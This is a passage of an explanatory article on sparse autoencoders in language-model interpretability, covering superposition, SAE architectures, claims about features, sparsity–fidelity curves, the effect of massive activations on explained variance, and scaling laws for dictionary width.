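# Metrics and figures that test claims about sparse autoencoder features

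## What do researchers claim about sparse autoencoder features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts, called features, that people can examine one at a time. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers' claims about features range from the most modest, that they add up to something close to the original activity, to the most ambitious, that they are the units in which the larger network computes.

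### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer. That list is the token's activation at that layer, and it is also a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. In many layers, each entry is called a neuron.

Trying to understand a network one neuron at a time mostly fails. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs like these are called polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that one cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties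 of its input than it has dimensions.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out how a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions. Each property gets a direction, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the properties present, each scaled by its strength. A space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, a readout along one also picks up a little of every overlapping property, which is called interference. In one experiment, they gave a tiny network five properties and two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important properties when all five were nearly always present, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

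*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why sparsity matters with an example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each representing one property. If only one property is present, with strength t, a readout along its direction gives t and a readout along either of the others gives −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so recovery is exact. If all three properties are present with equal strength, their contributions cancel and the activation is identical to that of an input with none of them, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

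### How the autoencoder rewrites an activation

An SAE tries to undo superposition. Its encoder maps the activation x to a longer list f of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder maps f back to an approximation of x:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

An SAE feature is one entry of f, together with the encoder weights that compute it and the column of the decoder matrix that it multiplies, called its decoder direction. The number of SAE features is the dictionary width. Many papers also use "feature" for whatever the network itself represents and uses. "Model variable" is a better term for this, because researchers dispute whether SAE features and model variables are the same.

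Take the activation (2.0, 3.5, 1.6) and a dictionary of six SAE features, with the decoder bias at zero. Suppose the encoder gives feature A an activation of 3, gives feature B an activation of 2, and leaves the other four at zero. If A has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and B the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), then

$$(2.0,\ 3.5,\ 1.6) = 3\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 2\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) + (0.2,\ -0.1,\ 0)$$

The last vector is the reconstruction error term, the part of the activation that the SAE misses. Two SAE features are active on this token. L0 is the average of this count over many tokens.

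Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first part of the loss is the squared error, 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The second is the penalty, which is the sum of the activations, 3 + 2 = 5, times a constant λ that sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.01, the total is 0.10. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the penalty, an SAE could reconstruct its input without separating anything. Designers also fix the length of the decoder directions, because otherwise training could double every direction, halve every activation and get a lower penalty for the same reconstruction.

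Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a public suite of SAE evaluations, list ten successors to this basic design. Five architectures recur throughout the literature:

- A ReLU SAE is the version above. Its penalty also shrinks the activations that it ought to leave alone.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE spreads that budget over a batch of tokens, so that a complicated token can use more SAE features than a simple one.
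- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each SAE feature and zeroes any activation below it.
- A Matryoshka SAE learns nested subsets of its dictionary, each of which must reconstruct the activation without the others, and this favours general features in the smaller subsets.

### Seven claims

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports extracting more than 4,000 features, a large number of them interpretable, from a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. "Interpretable" suggests more than it strictly means, and later papers have made many other claims about features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 critical survey of 138 studies, distinguishes four outcomes: whether an SAE recovers a specified structure, whether descriptions of its features make discriminating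 predictions, whether an explanation identifies computation that the original model uses, and whether the features are useful for a task. A somewhat finer division gives seven claims, each of which can be refuted in a different way.

1. SAE features reconstruct the activation sparsely. A large error at the chosen sparsity would count against this, as would much worse predictions from the model once the reconstruction replaces the activation (explained variance and loss recovered are the usual measures).
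2. Each SAE feature responds to one nameable concept. Frequent activity on text without the concept counts against the claim, and so does silence on text that contains it.
3. Decoder directions have meaningful geometry, so that the angles and distances between them reflect relations between concepts. The claim is in trouble if random directions, or the same directions with shuffled labels, show the same pattern.
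4. SAE features form a hierarchy, with a general one such as "mammal" above a specific one such as "pig". A "mammal" feature that stays silent on pigs is a counterexample, and Karvonen and colleagues explain that the pressure towards sparsity encourages exactly this.
5. Steering with an SAE feature, which means adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the activations, controls behaviour. Unchanged output would count against it. So would garbled output, or an equal effect from an arbitrary direction of the same length.
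6. The model uses SAE features in its own computation. If ablation (setting a feature's activation to zero or to its mean) changes nothing on ordinary text, that is evidence against use. It is not conclusive, since a redundant pathway may compensate.
7. SAE features match model variables, and another training run would find them again. A feature with no counterpart in a second SAE, trained on the same activations from a different random start, counts against this. Finding a counterpart is weaker news than it sounds, because two runs can make the same mistake.

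A claim on the list does not necessarily support the one below it. Shi and colleagues sort claims into six levels of their own, from statistical presence in the activation to an account that predicts the results of new interventions, and they warn against treating such levels as a chain of implications.

### A feature labelled "French text"

An SAE feature might be labeled "French text" because its strongest activations all fall on French sentences. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) looked for language-specific features by running translations of the same sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For each SAE feature, it took the mean activation on one language and subtracted the mean over the other nine. The features with the largest difference for French are French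 features by this measure. But in six of the model's layers, the feature ranked second for French is also in the top two for Spanish. Comparing that feature's activations on French and Japanese would support the label "French text", even though a comparison with Spanish would undermine it. Neither result would change how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations, so sparse reconstruction can succeed even when the claim that a feature represents one nameable concept fails.

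A feature that clearly favours French may still need a more careful label. Deng and colleagues found that the French features respond less to a French noun when a Spanish sentence precedes it, so their activation depends on the surrounding language as well as the word.

Even if a feature's label is correct, steering with that feature can still work poorly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, towards one language at a time and let it write without a prompt. One sample switches from English to French mid-sentence. But steering did not always work, and stronger steering produced more incoherent text along with more of the target language. They also added many features at once, across several layers, so their successes are little evidence of what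 any single "French text" feature would do.

Even if steering works too, the model may not use the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from a published counterexample. Suppose a French sentence produces the activation (2, 0, 1) and an English one produces (0, 0, 0), and the later layers compute how French the next word should be by adding the second and third numbers. The French sentence scores 1 and the English one scores 0. Copying the French sentence's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 into the English activation gives (1, 1, 0), which also scores 1. The copy has this effect even though the later layers ignore the first number and the second is 0 for both sentences.

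Everything about this direction looks right. The component along it is large on French and zero on English, and transferring it produces the French output. Yet the unmodified model takes its answer entirely from the third number, which the intervention never touched. The edit read from a coordinate that the model ignores and wrote to one that normally lies idle. (The languages are only a gloss here; the original example is abstract and makes no claim that trained SAEs generally fail in this way.)

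Deng and colleagues removed everything along the top two French directions from Gemma's activations, and the model's prediction loss rose much more on French than on other languages. This is strong evidence that the model uses those directions, but it doesn't show whether a second SAE would find the same two features or a different number of them.

### How strong is the evidence for a claim?

The claims differ in kind and in how well they are supported. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for four claims separately in a table, condensed below.

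| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description fits the feature | A label that rests on selected activating examples | The description predicts activity on unseen text, both with and without the concept | It also survives near misses and counterexamples, and separates the feature from similar ones |
| Features predict or diagnose an outcome | A correlation on the training data | Accuracy on held-out data, next to a relevant baseline | Generalisation and calibration tests, equal supervision for the baseline, checks for confounding and leakage |
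| The feature has a role in the mechanism | Co-activation, or changes in behaviour without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Inputs that vary the meaning, controls for reconstruction error, tests of alternative pathways |
| Features control a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Matched baselines, plus tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

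By this standard, a handful of steering samples is weak evidence, however impressive they are, and so is a label written from a feature's strongest activations. Each grade applies to a claim in a given setting, so one paper can offer strong evidence for a description and weak evidence for a mechanism. The table has no rows for geometry, hierarchy or recurrence across training runs. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss these elsewhere but offer no comparable scale for them. They caution that a learned hierarchy need not correspond to linguistic structure or to a causal circuit.

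### The missing answer key

Most of these difficulties would shrink if researchers had a list of the model variables in a trained language model, because they could compare the SAE's dictionary with it and count the matches. No such list exists, and it is unclear what should go on it. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature in this sense. The first, "any function of the input", includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "any property that humans understand", excludes properties that a network has learned but people have not discovered. They leaned towards the third, "any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", but conceded that it is slightly circular.

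The training loss cannot show whether SAE features match the variables a model uses. Features A and B reconstructed the activation above at a loss of 0.10. A different dictionary might contain a single direction along the sum of their two contributions. One SAE feature with an activation of about 4.33 would then give the same reconstruction at a loss of about 0.093. On this token the merged feature has the lower loss, even if the model treats A and B as separate variables. Karvonen and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token, which could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing.

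Researchers therefore fall back on proxies, quantities they can compute without the list and hope will rise and fall with success. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) warns that a noisy proxy leads researchers to pursue changes that only look better and to miss real improvements.

Synthetic data partly solve this problem, because researchers build the activations as sparse sums of fixed directions that they choose. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) supplies activations built from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, pairs each SAE feature with its best match among them, and computes how precisely the feature tracks that direction. In a separate experiment with 128 known directions, Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50. Nobody can calculate such a recovery rate for Gemma or Llama, because it is still a hypothesis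 that a language model's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions.

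## What does a sparsity–fidelity curve show?

The claim that a few SAE features add up to nearly the original activation is the easiest to measure. Researchers count how many features are active, measure how much of the activation is missing, and plot one against the other. This sparsity–fidelity curve is the standard figure in papers that introduce a new kind of SAE. It is good evidence about compression, but it is much less clear that better compression means better features, and at some settings it seems not to.

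### Sparsity and error

L0 measures sparsity, and the simplest measure of error is the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared length of the reconstruction error term, averaged over tokens:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f(x)\rVert_0\big], \qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2\big]$$

Here ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in f(x). The token in the earlier example, with features A and B active, would contribute 2 to the first average and 0.05 to the second.

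An MSE means little by itself, because doubling every activation in the model would quadruple it. Explained variance removes the scale. It compares the SAE with a reconstruction that ignores its input and always returns the mean activation x̄:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and the constant reconstruction scores 0. Many papers instead report the fraction on the right as the "fraction of variance unexplained".

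Both measures stop at the activation. A small error may lie in a direction that later layers depend on, and a large one in a direction that they ignore. To find out, researchers put the reconstruction in place of the activation, let the model finish its computation and measure its cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and the unit is the nat. Write H_orig for the loss of the untouched model, H_SAE for the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H_ref for the loss when something uninformative replaces the activation. Then

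$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{ref}}-H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_{\text{ref}}-H_{\text{orig}}}, \qquad \text{loss increase} = H_{\text{SAE}}-H_{\text{orig}}$$

Karvonen and colleagues use zero-ablation as the reference point, replacing the activation with a vector of zeros. The mean activation could be used instead, but it gives a different score. In an invented example, a model has a loss of 3.0 nats, which rises to 11.0 when zeros replace the activation and to 5.0 when the mean does. Replacing the activation with reconstructions from two SAEs gives losses of 3.3 and 3.1.

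| | Loss increase | Loss recovered (zero-ablation) | Loss recovered (mean-ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | 0.3 nats | 7.7 / 8 = 96.25% | 1.7 / 2 = 85% |
| Second SAE | 0.1 nats | 7.9 / 8 = 98.75% | 1.9 / 2 = 95% |

The SAEs are the same in the last two columns. The later layers don't normally receive zeros as input, so the model fails badly on them, and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The first SAE's 96% is compatible with a serious loss of quality, because an extra 0.3 nats multiplies perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 1.35, from 20 to 27. Papers should report the raw increase in loss next to any percentage because it needs no reference point, though it still depends on the model and the test text.

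*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the loss increase and explained variance side by side for SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. A reader would have missed two effects by looking only at explained variance. First, raising L0 from 80 to 160 generally improved the loss but barely changed the explained variance averaged over layers. Second, the SAEs on the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to) recovered the model's performance markedly less well in layers 2 to 4 than in the first two layers, even though explained variance stayed high through most of the network.

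### Drawing the curve

Each trained SAE gives one point, so a curve needs several SAEs per method. He et al. trained two sparsity levels for each width, which is enough to show the curve's direction but not its shape. Karvonen et al. aimed for six L0 values (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640) for each of seven architectures at each of three dictionary widths. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

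Sparsity–fidelity curves are comparable only if the SAEs have the same dictionary width, are trained on the same layer, and cover overlapping L0 ranges. Wider dictionaries usually reconstruct better at the same L0, so a new method with twice as many features has an advantage unrelated to the method itself. Layers differ in how hard they are to reconstruct and in how much damage an error does. Getting the L0 ranges to overlap takes some care, because researchers can set L0 directly in a TopK SAE but must adjust it indirectly in a ReLU SAE, through the strength of the sparsity penalty. If one method has points at L0 values from 20 to 60 and another from 90 to 300, the plot only confirms the known result that denser SAEs reconstruct better.

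One method dominates another if, for every SAE the second produces, the first produces one that is at least as sparse and at least as accurate, and better on at least one of the two. On the plot, the dominant method's curve lies on the better side throughout the range the two curves share. Curves often cross, and then each method is better in only part of the range. A gap between curves is not evidence that one method is better if it is smaller than the spread between repeated training runs of the same method.

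On Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen and colleagues found a clear ranking below an L0 of 100. From best to worst, it was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated SAEs (which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly), Matryoshka, p-anneal (a ReLU SAE whose penalty changes during training) and the plain ReLU SAE. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences shrank until only p-anneal and ReLU were clearly behind. A paper that tested only at an L0 of 300 could therefore correctly report that the other five designs are about equal, even though BatchTopK does best at an L0 of 40.

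They also included a baseline from principal component analysis (PCA), which describes activations by the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. PCA with all its components reconstructs the activations perfectly, but its L0 roughly equals the number of dimensions. An SAE with an L0 near that number is barely sparser than full PCA.

### Better curves and better features

An SAE can score perfectly on both sparsity and fidelity and still be useless. Karvonen and colleagues' infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 would be a lookup table, with a separate decoder direction for every activation. We learn nothing general about the model from a feature that is active for only one activation, because the dictionary just repeats the data in a longer format. No real SAE is infinitely wide, but the example shows that neither axis measures whether a feature recurs across contexts.

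In practice the problem is milder but still visible. Matryoshka SAEs trail TopK and BatchTopK on the curve, yet Karvonen and colleagues found that they perform best on five of the suite's eight metrics, especially at L0 values between 40 and 200. They show the least feature absorption and do best at k-sparse probing with a single feature. They also lead on three tests that edit features: changing one fact about an entity while leaving its other attributes alone, removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier, and disabling one class of a classifier without hurting the others. A plausible explanation is that nesting reduces accuracy somewhat but keeps general features from being broken up.

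Other rankings also depend on the metric. Gated SAEs do better than p-anneal SAEs on loss recovered but worse on absorption. The ReLU SAE has the worst curve, but wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 gave the best single-feature probing results in the suite. Most of the evidence for these reversals comes from one layer of one small model, and the Matryoshka advantage on the unwanted-correlation test did not appear in the even smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that Pythia represents the tested concepts too weakly. In Gemma, too, Matryoshka SAEs often lose their advantage above an L0 of 200.

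They conclude that a good curve is "necessary but not sufficient". It is hard to dispute that a good curve is not sufficient, but whether it is necessary depends on which part of the curve one looks at.

### Choosing L0

Readers use a sparsity–fidelity plot to find the most accurate SAE at whatever L0 they prefer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 instead has a correct value, and that an SAE trained far from it learns the wrong features.

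A small invented example shows why. A and B are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the SAE can use at most one active feature per token. Out of ten tokens, one contains A alone, one contains B alone, one contains both, and seven contain neither. The correct dictionary, A and B, is exact except on the token with both, where it has to drop one direction and has a squared error of 1. If the second direction is instead 0.6A + 0.8B, the dictionary fits the token with B alone a little worse (an error of 0.36) but almost captures the token with both (0.04), so the total error falls from 1 to 0.40. The tokens contain 0.4 directions on average, but the SAE can use only 0.3 features, so the dictionary with the lowest error has a "B" feature that is partly A.

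Chanin and Garriga-Alonso produced the same effect by training SAEs on synthetic activations made from five known directions, with an average of two active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and four of its features gained a component of the fifth direction, which tended to be active when theirs were. When they made the correlation negative, the component became negative. In a language model, a feature for French poetry would then contain a small negative component of every topic that rarely appears near French poetry.

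Their larger experiment used 50 known directions, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE reached an MSE of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the correct directions, held to the same L0, scored 4.88. At L0 values of 1 and 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, although their features bore little resemblance to the true directions. A researcher who found the correct dictionary and plotted it below an L0 of 11 would therefore see a worse curve than the trained SAEs' and reject it.

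Too high an L0 also mixes features, but less thoroughly. At 18, many features were still correct, while at 5 every one was affected.

The synthetic setting is easier than a language model. All its directions are perpendicular, and there are more dimensions (100) than directions, so there is no superposition to undo. Nobody can count the directions that are active in Gemma, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions as an indirect guide to the true L0. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. If many features contain pieces of the same few directions, they are more similar to one another and the average rises. In the synthetic data, the average is lowest at the true L0.

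Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and found that the average jumps at low L0 in both models. The last L0 before the jump is around 200, and k-sparse probing on more than 100 tasks peaks at about the same L0. This agreement is the best evidence that the guide tracks something useful, but the guide is not precise. For one Gemma layer, the average is nearly flat over a wide range of L0 that includes its minimum, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust the guide more to rule out clearly wrong values than to find the best one.

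There may not be a single best L0. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, most features overlapped less with arbitrary activations than at 200, but a group of others overlapped a great deal. This may be because 750 is too high for some features and too low for others. A JumpReLU SAE should handle this better than a BatchTopK SAE because it has a separate threshold for each feature, and it did score better on probing at high L0.

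Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that L0 values below 100 are very common among public SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues recommend sweeping L0 from 20 to 200 and call 50 to 150 a reasonable compromise, since lower values often help human interpretability while higher ones help reconstruction and reduce absorption. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Karvonen and colleagues are looking for the best average over several tasks, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are concerned with recovering the right directions, and 200 is at the edge of the recommended sweep. But if the argument about mixing carries over to language models, the SAEs in the left-hand part of most published curves, where the architectures are easiest to tell apart, have all learned wrong directions.

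### When one direction holds almost all the variance

Explained variance has another weakness, unrelated to L0. It weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and in many language models one direction accounts for far more of the variance than all the others combined.

The cause is massive activations, a few very large values that models produce in a small number of dimensions and tokens, often including the first token of a text. Earlier research links them to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. Massive activations are so large that they can dominate the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance. In the preprint *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that PC1 holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten open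 models.

The effect on explained variance follows from a short calculation. Split the reconstruction error into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, their squared lengths add up to the total squared error. Let w₁ be the share of the variance along PC1, and write FVU for the fraction of variance unexplained. Dividing each part by its own variance gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

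where "content" is Delisle and Tan's name for everything outside PC1. The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

Qwen 2.5 7B is the worst case. Of every 100,000 units of variance, 99,888 lie along PC1 and 112 lie elsewhere. The SAE misses 37 units, so its explained variance is 99.96%. But nearly all of those 37 units lie outside PC1, where the SAE therefore misses about 33% of the variance. The reported error understates this by a factor of about 890. This calculation treats all the missed variance as lying outside PC1, an approximation that is accurate to within 0.2% in the nine models where it was measured.

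The SAE misses a third of the content, so it captures far less than 99.96%, but it still does better than either version of PCA. With 64 coefficients outside PC1, ordinary PCA misses 59% of the content in this model, and a version that picks the best 64 components for each token misses 47%.

### Why the most damaging features fail to recur

PC1 also distorts a common method of ranking features by importance, in which researchers ablate each SAE feature in the reconstruction and measure how much the model's loss rises. One would expect the top-ranked features to be the most likely to recur in a second training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features of a wide SAE on Llama 3 8B recurred when they changed nothing but the random seed.

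Delisle and Tan counted a feature as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some decoder direction in the second SAE. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 expected among 50 features picked at random.

This happens because an SAE can build PC1 in endless ways. Let v be the direction of PC1 and u any direction perpendicular to it. The SAE can use one feature along v, or a pair, 0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u, which sum to v because the u parts cancel. Another run may learn a pair that reconstructs v equally well but uses u′, a direction perpendicular to both v and u. A feature from the first pair and one from the second have a cosine similarity of only 0.25, so they fail the matching test.

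The same cancellation inflates the ablation scores. Removing one member of the pair leaves the other's u part uncancelled, so the model receives a large, spurious push in that direction. To test this, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature's contribution that lies outside PC1. This reproduced 88–100% of the damage in GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, and 71% in Llama 3.1 8B. A high score therefore often reflects how the SAE divided up one direction, and gives little evidence of how the language model depends on that feature.

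TopK SAEs are prone to this because they limit how many features are active but not how large the activations are. In the example, the pair needs two activations of 1 while a single aligned feature needs only one, so a penalty on total activation favours the single feature. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the shared fraction of the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with less than 1% change in L0 or content error. Plain ReLU SAEs, which have the penalty by design and come last on the sparsity–fidelity curve, had shared fractions of 95–100% in every model tested.

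With the penalty, the runs still split PC1 across many features, but they did so in more similar ways. The number of features partly aligned with PC1 grew from about 65 to about 1,300, and these features still filled most of the top 50.

### Taking the dominant direction out

Delisle and Tan's correction, which they call bypass, keeps PC1 away from the SAE altogether. They subtract the mean activation μ, compute the component along v and remove it:

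$$r = (x-\mu) - \big(v^\top(x-\mu)\big)\,v$$

The SAE learns to reconstruct r. The mean and the exact PC1 component are added to the reconstruction before it goes back into the language model, so the model still receives the signal behind its attention sinks.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Reported explained variance | Content missed | Content missed with bypass | Top 50 shared, before and after |
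|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 6% → 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 5.5% → 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 39.5% → 94.5% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 6% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 20.6% | 87% → 93.5% |

Matching improves greatly wherever PC1 dominates, but reconstruction improves greatly only for Qwen, where the increase in loss also fell by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. Part of the gain comes from the extra coefficient that carries PC1. When Delisle and Tan removed one active feature to compensate, Qwen kept 99% of its improvement in content error and three other models kept 68–80%.

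Bypass repairs the error score and the top of the importance ranking, but it doesn't make the whole dictionary reproducible. Across all features, the shared fraction stayed between 44% and 68%. Bypass also didn't help with k-sparse probing, where the average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point in every model.

For an existing SAE, a fix that takes less compute is to leave the SAE unchanged and drop from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excludes between 0.7% and 4% of the features in use, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recur in other runs. The new top features also affect the loss much less. In GPT-2, their average effect is 0.013 nats, compared with 0.097 for the features they replace.

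How much the problem affects published SAEs depends on how their makers prepared the activations. Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs on only five million tokens, a hundredth of what Karvonen and colleagues used, but they also checked public releases. For the first Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the content error is at most about 5% larger than the reported error. For Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice as large. For Qwen Scope, a public suite for Qwen models, it is about 99 times as large. That ratio drops to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan filter out the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths, as the makers of Qwen Scope did in training. This effect may be why explained variance barely changed with L0 in He and colleagues' Qwen3 results, although they did not test for it.

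Skipping the first token cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share remains at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. A paper that reports explained variance should therefore give either w₁ for the tokens it scored or the content error itself.

A sparsity–fidelity plot for a single model and layer can still rank methods correctly. If every SAE on it reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, every reported error is too small by the same factor, so the order of the methods doesn't change. This doesn't hold for comparisons between layers or models, and even on a single plot, some SAEs may not reconstruct PC1 that well. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on whitened Qwen activations, which they had rescaled so that the directions vary by similar amounts. Content error fell by 39% relative to the standard SAE, slightly more than with bypass. But total error rose to 2.4 times the standard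 value, so the whitened SAE would have come last on an ordinary plot of explained variance.

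## What can a scaling plot show about larger dictionaries?

A scaling plot shows how a measure of quality, usually reconstruction loss, changes as an SAE or its training run grows. Researchers use these plots to decide how large an SAE to train and to argue that larger dictionaries capture more of what a model represents. The second use is much harder to justify, because loss can fall steadily even when larger SAEs capture almost nothing new.

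### What goes on the axes

The horizontal axis can show any of five quantities, and each slope has a clear meaning only if certain other quantities stay constant.

| Horizontal axis | Hold fixed | What the slope measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary width | L0, layer, and training tokens (or train every SAE to convergence) | The benefit of more features at equal sparsity |
| Training tokens | Width, L0, and the share of activations that are new | The benefit of longer training |
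| Unique activations | Width, L0, and total training tokens | The benefit of more varied data |
| Compute | L0, layer, and the rule for choosing width and tokens | The best loss that a given budget can buy |
| L0 | Width and training tokens | The benefit of more active features, as on a sparsity–fidelity curve |

A large dictionary's nominal width can overstate how many features it uses, because some are dead, meaning that they never activate. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) count a feature as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of features were dead when they took no countermeasures, and they mention an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. In their own largest SAE, only 7% of the 16 million features were dead. A plot against nominal width can therefore make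 an improvement from better training look like an effect of size.

### The scaling law for width and L0

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained TopK SAEs on activations from five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They first looked for the lowest error at each level of compute, the usual way to study how language models scale. They called this "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, because people train SAEs to get features, and a wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily. They then trained SAEs until the error stopped improving. The number of tokens this took grew roughly as the width to the power 0.65, so an SAE twice as wide needed about 1.6 times as many tokens.

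For the converged SAEs, they fitted a joint law with six constants. With the fitted values filled in, it is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

Here n is the width, k is the number of active features per token, and L is the fraction of variance unexplained. The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second is a floor that no width removes, although a higher k lowers it. The exponent on n contains k, so width helps more when more features are active:

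| Active features (k) | Loss at width 16,384 | Loss at width 65,536 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Gao and colleagues had been unsure whether there should be a floor. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that a dictionary can hardly model.

The fitted constants come from one layer of one model family. The law holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions. At k = 32, larger language models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and the SAEs' error fell more slowly with width. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) examines whether the law changes systematically from layer to layer, which the original fit left open.

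Widening the SAE to 16 million features did not fully restore GPT-4's performance. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute, although the loss recovered, measured against zero-ablation, was 98.2%.

Gao and colleagues also tested features directly by measuring how well the single best SAE feature in a GPT-2 dictionary predicted the answer on each of 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or language. Wider dictionaries generally did better. This is closer to evidence of discovery than a falling MSE is, but searching more features also tends to produce a better match by chance, and the tasks cover only concepts the researchers thought to include.

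### How loss can fall without discoveries

A wider dictionary gives a longer code for each activation. The code specifies which features are active and how strongly. If 32 features are active, quadrupling the width adds about two bits per active feature, or 64 bits per token. Those bits can encode a variable that the smaller dictionary missed, or describe one it already captured in finer detail.

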